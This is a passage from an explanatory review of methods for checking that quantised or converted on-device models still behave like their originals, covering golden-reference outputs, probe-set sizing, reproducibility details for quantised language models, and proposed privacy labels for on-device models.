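*AIPC* (2026) describes how an AI agent can prepare PyTorch models for Qualcomm's chips. Before converting anything, the agent runs the original model on sample inputs and saves the outputs and some intermediate results as a "golden reference". It then checks each later version against this reference, including any quantised one. If the outputs first diverge after quantisation, the developer knows which step to repair and doesn't have to search the whole process, as they would if they had tested only the finished file.

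*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* proposes a set of test inputs, called probes, that is cheap enough to run before every release. Its purpose is to reveal changed decisions that the overall accuracy can hide. The number of probes matters, because a small random set can easily miss a rare change. If conversion changes a share d of all decisions, the probability that n random probes miss every change is

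(1 − d)ⁿ.

If the deployed model's decisions differ from the original's on 2% of inputs, a test of 50 random inputs has a 36% chance of missing every change, and developers would need 149 to bring that chance below 5%. They may need fewer if they choose inputs near the original model's decision boundary, where a small numerical difference is most likely to reverse the decision. Those inputs would be good for detecting changes but would overestimate how many users the changes affect.

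For language models, *Inference for Reasoning Models* advises developers to approve a particular file and setup, not a level of precision. A label such as "INT4" means only that the model uses 4-bit integers. To reproduce a test, other people need to know the original weights, the quantisation method, the calibration data, any layers left unquantised, the runtime version and the hardware. The recommended procedure is to compare the quantised model with its exact original under the same settings, repeat small or noisy tests, and use tasks that people will actually give the model. A model that lost no accuracy on a general knowledge test could still perform worse at writing code.

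All three proposals use the original model as the standard, so they can detect damage from conversion but not faults the original already had. If the original estimates that a toddler is 13 and the converted model gives the same estimate, the conversion passes. Developers still need a separate safety test, run through the app's own preprocessing, with correct answers for the groups and situations that matter.

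The TikTok and Instagram study suggests giving users some of this information as well. Under its proposal, an app's privacy label would list what its on-device models analyse, how often they run, what triggers them, what they produce and why. The study also suggests a benchmark of how well the models work in different contexts. Someone would have to create and audit these labels, and the study notes that developers already have trouble filling in the existing ones.
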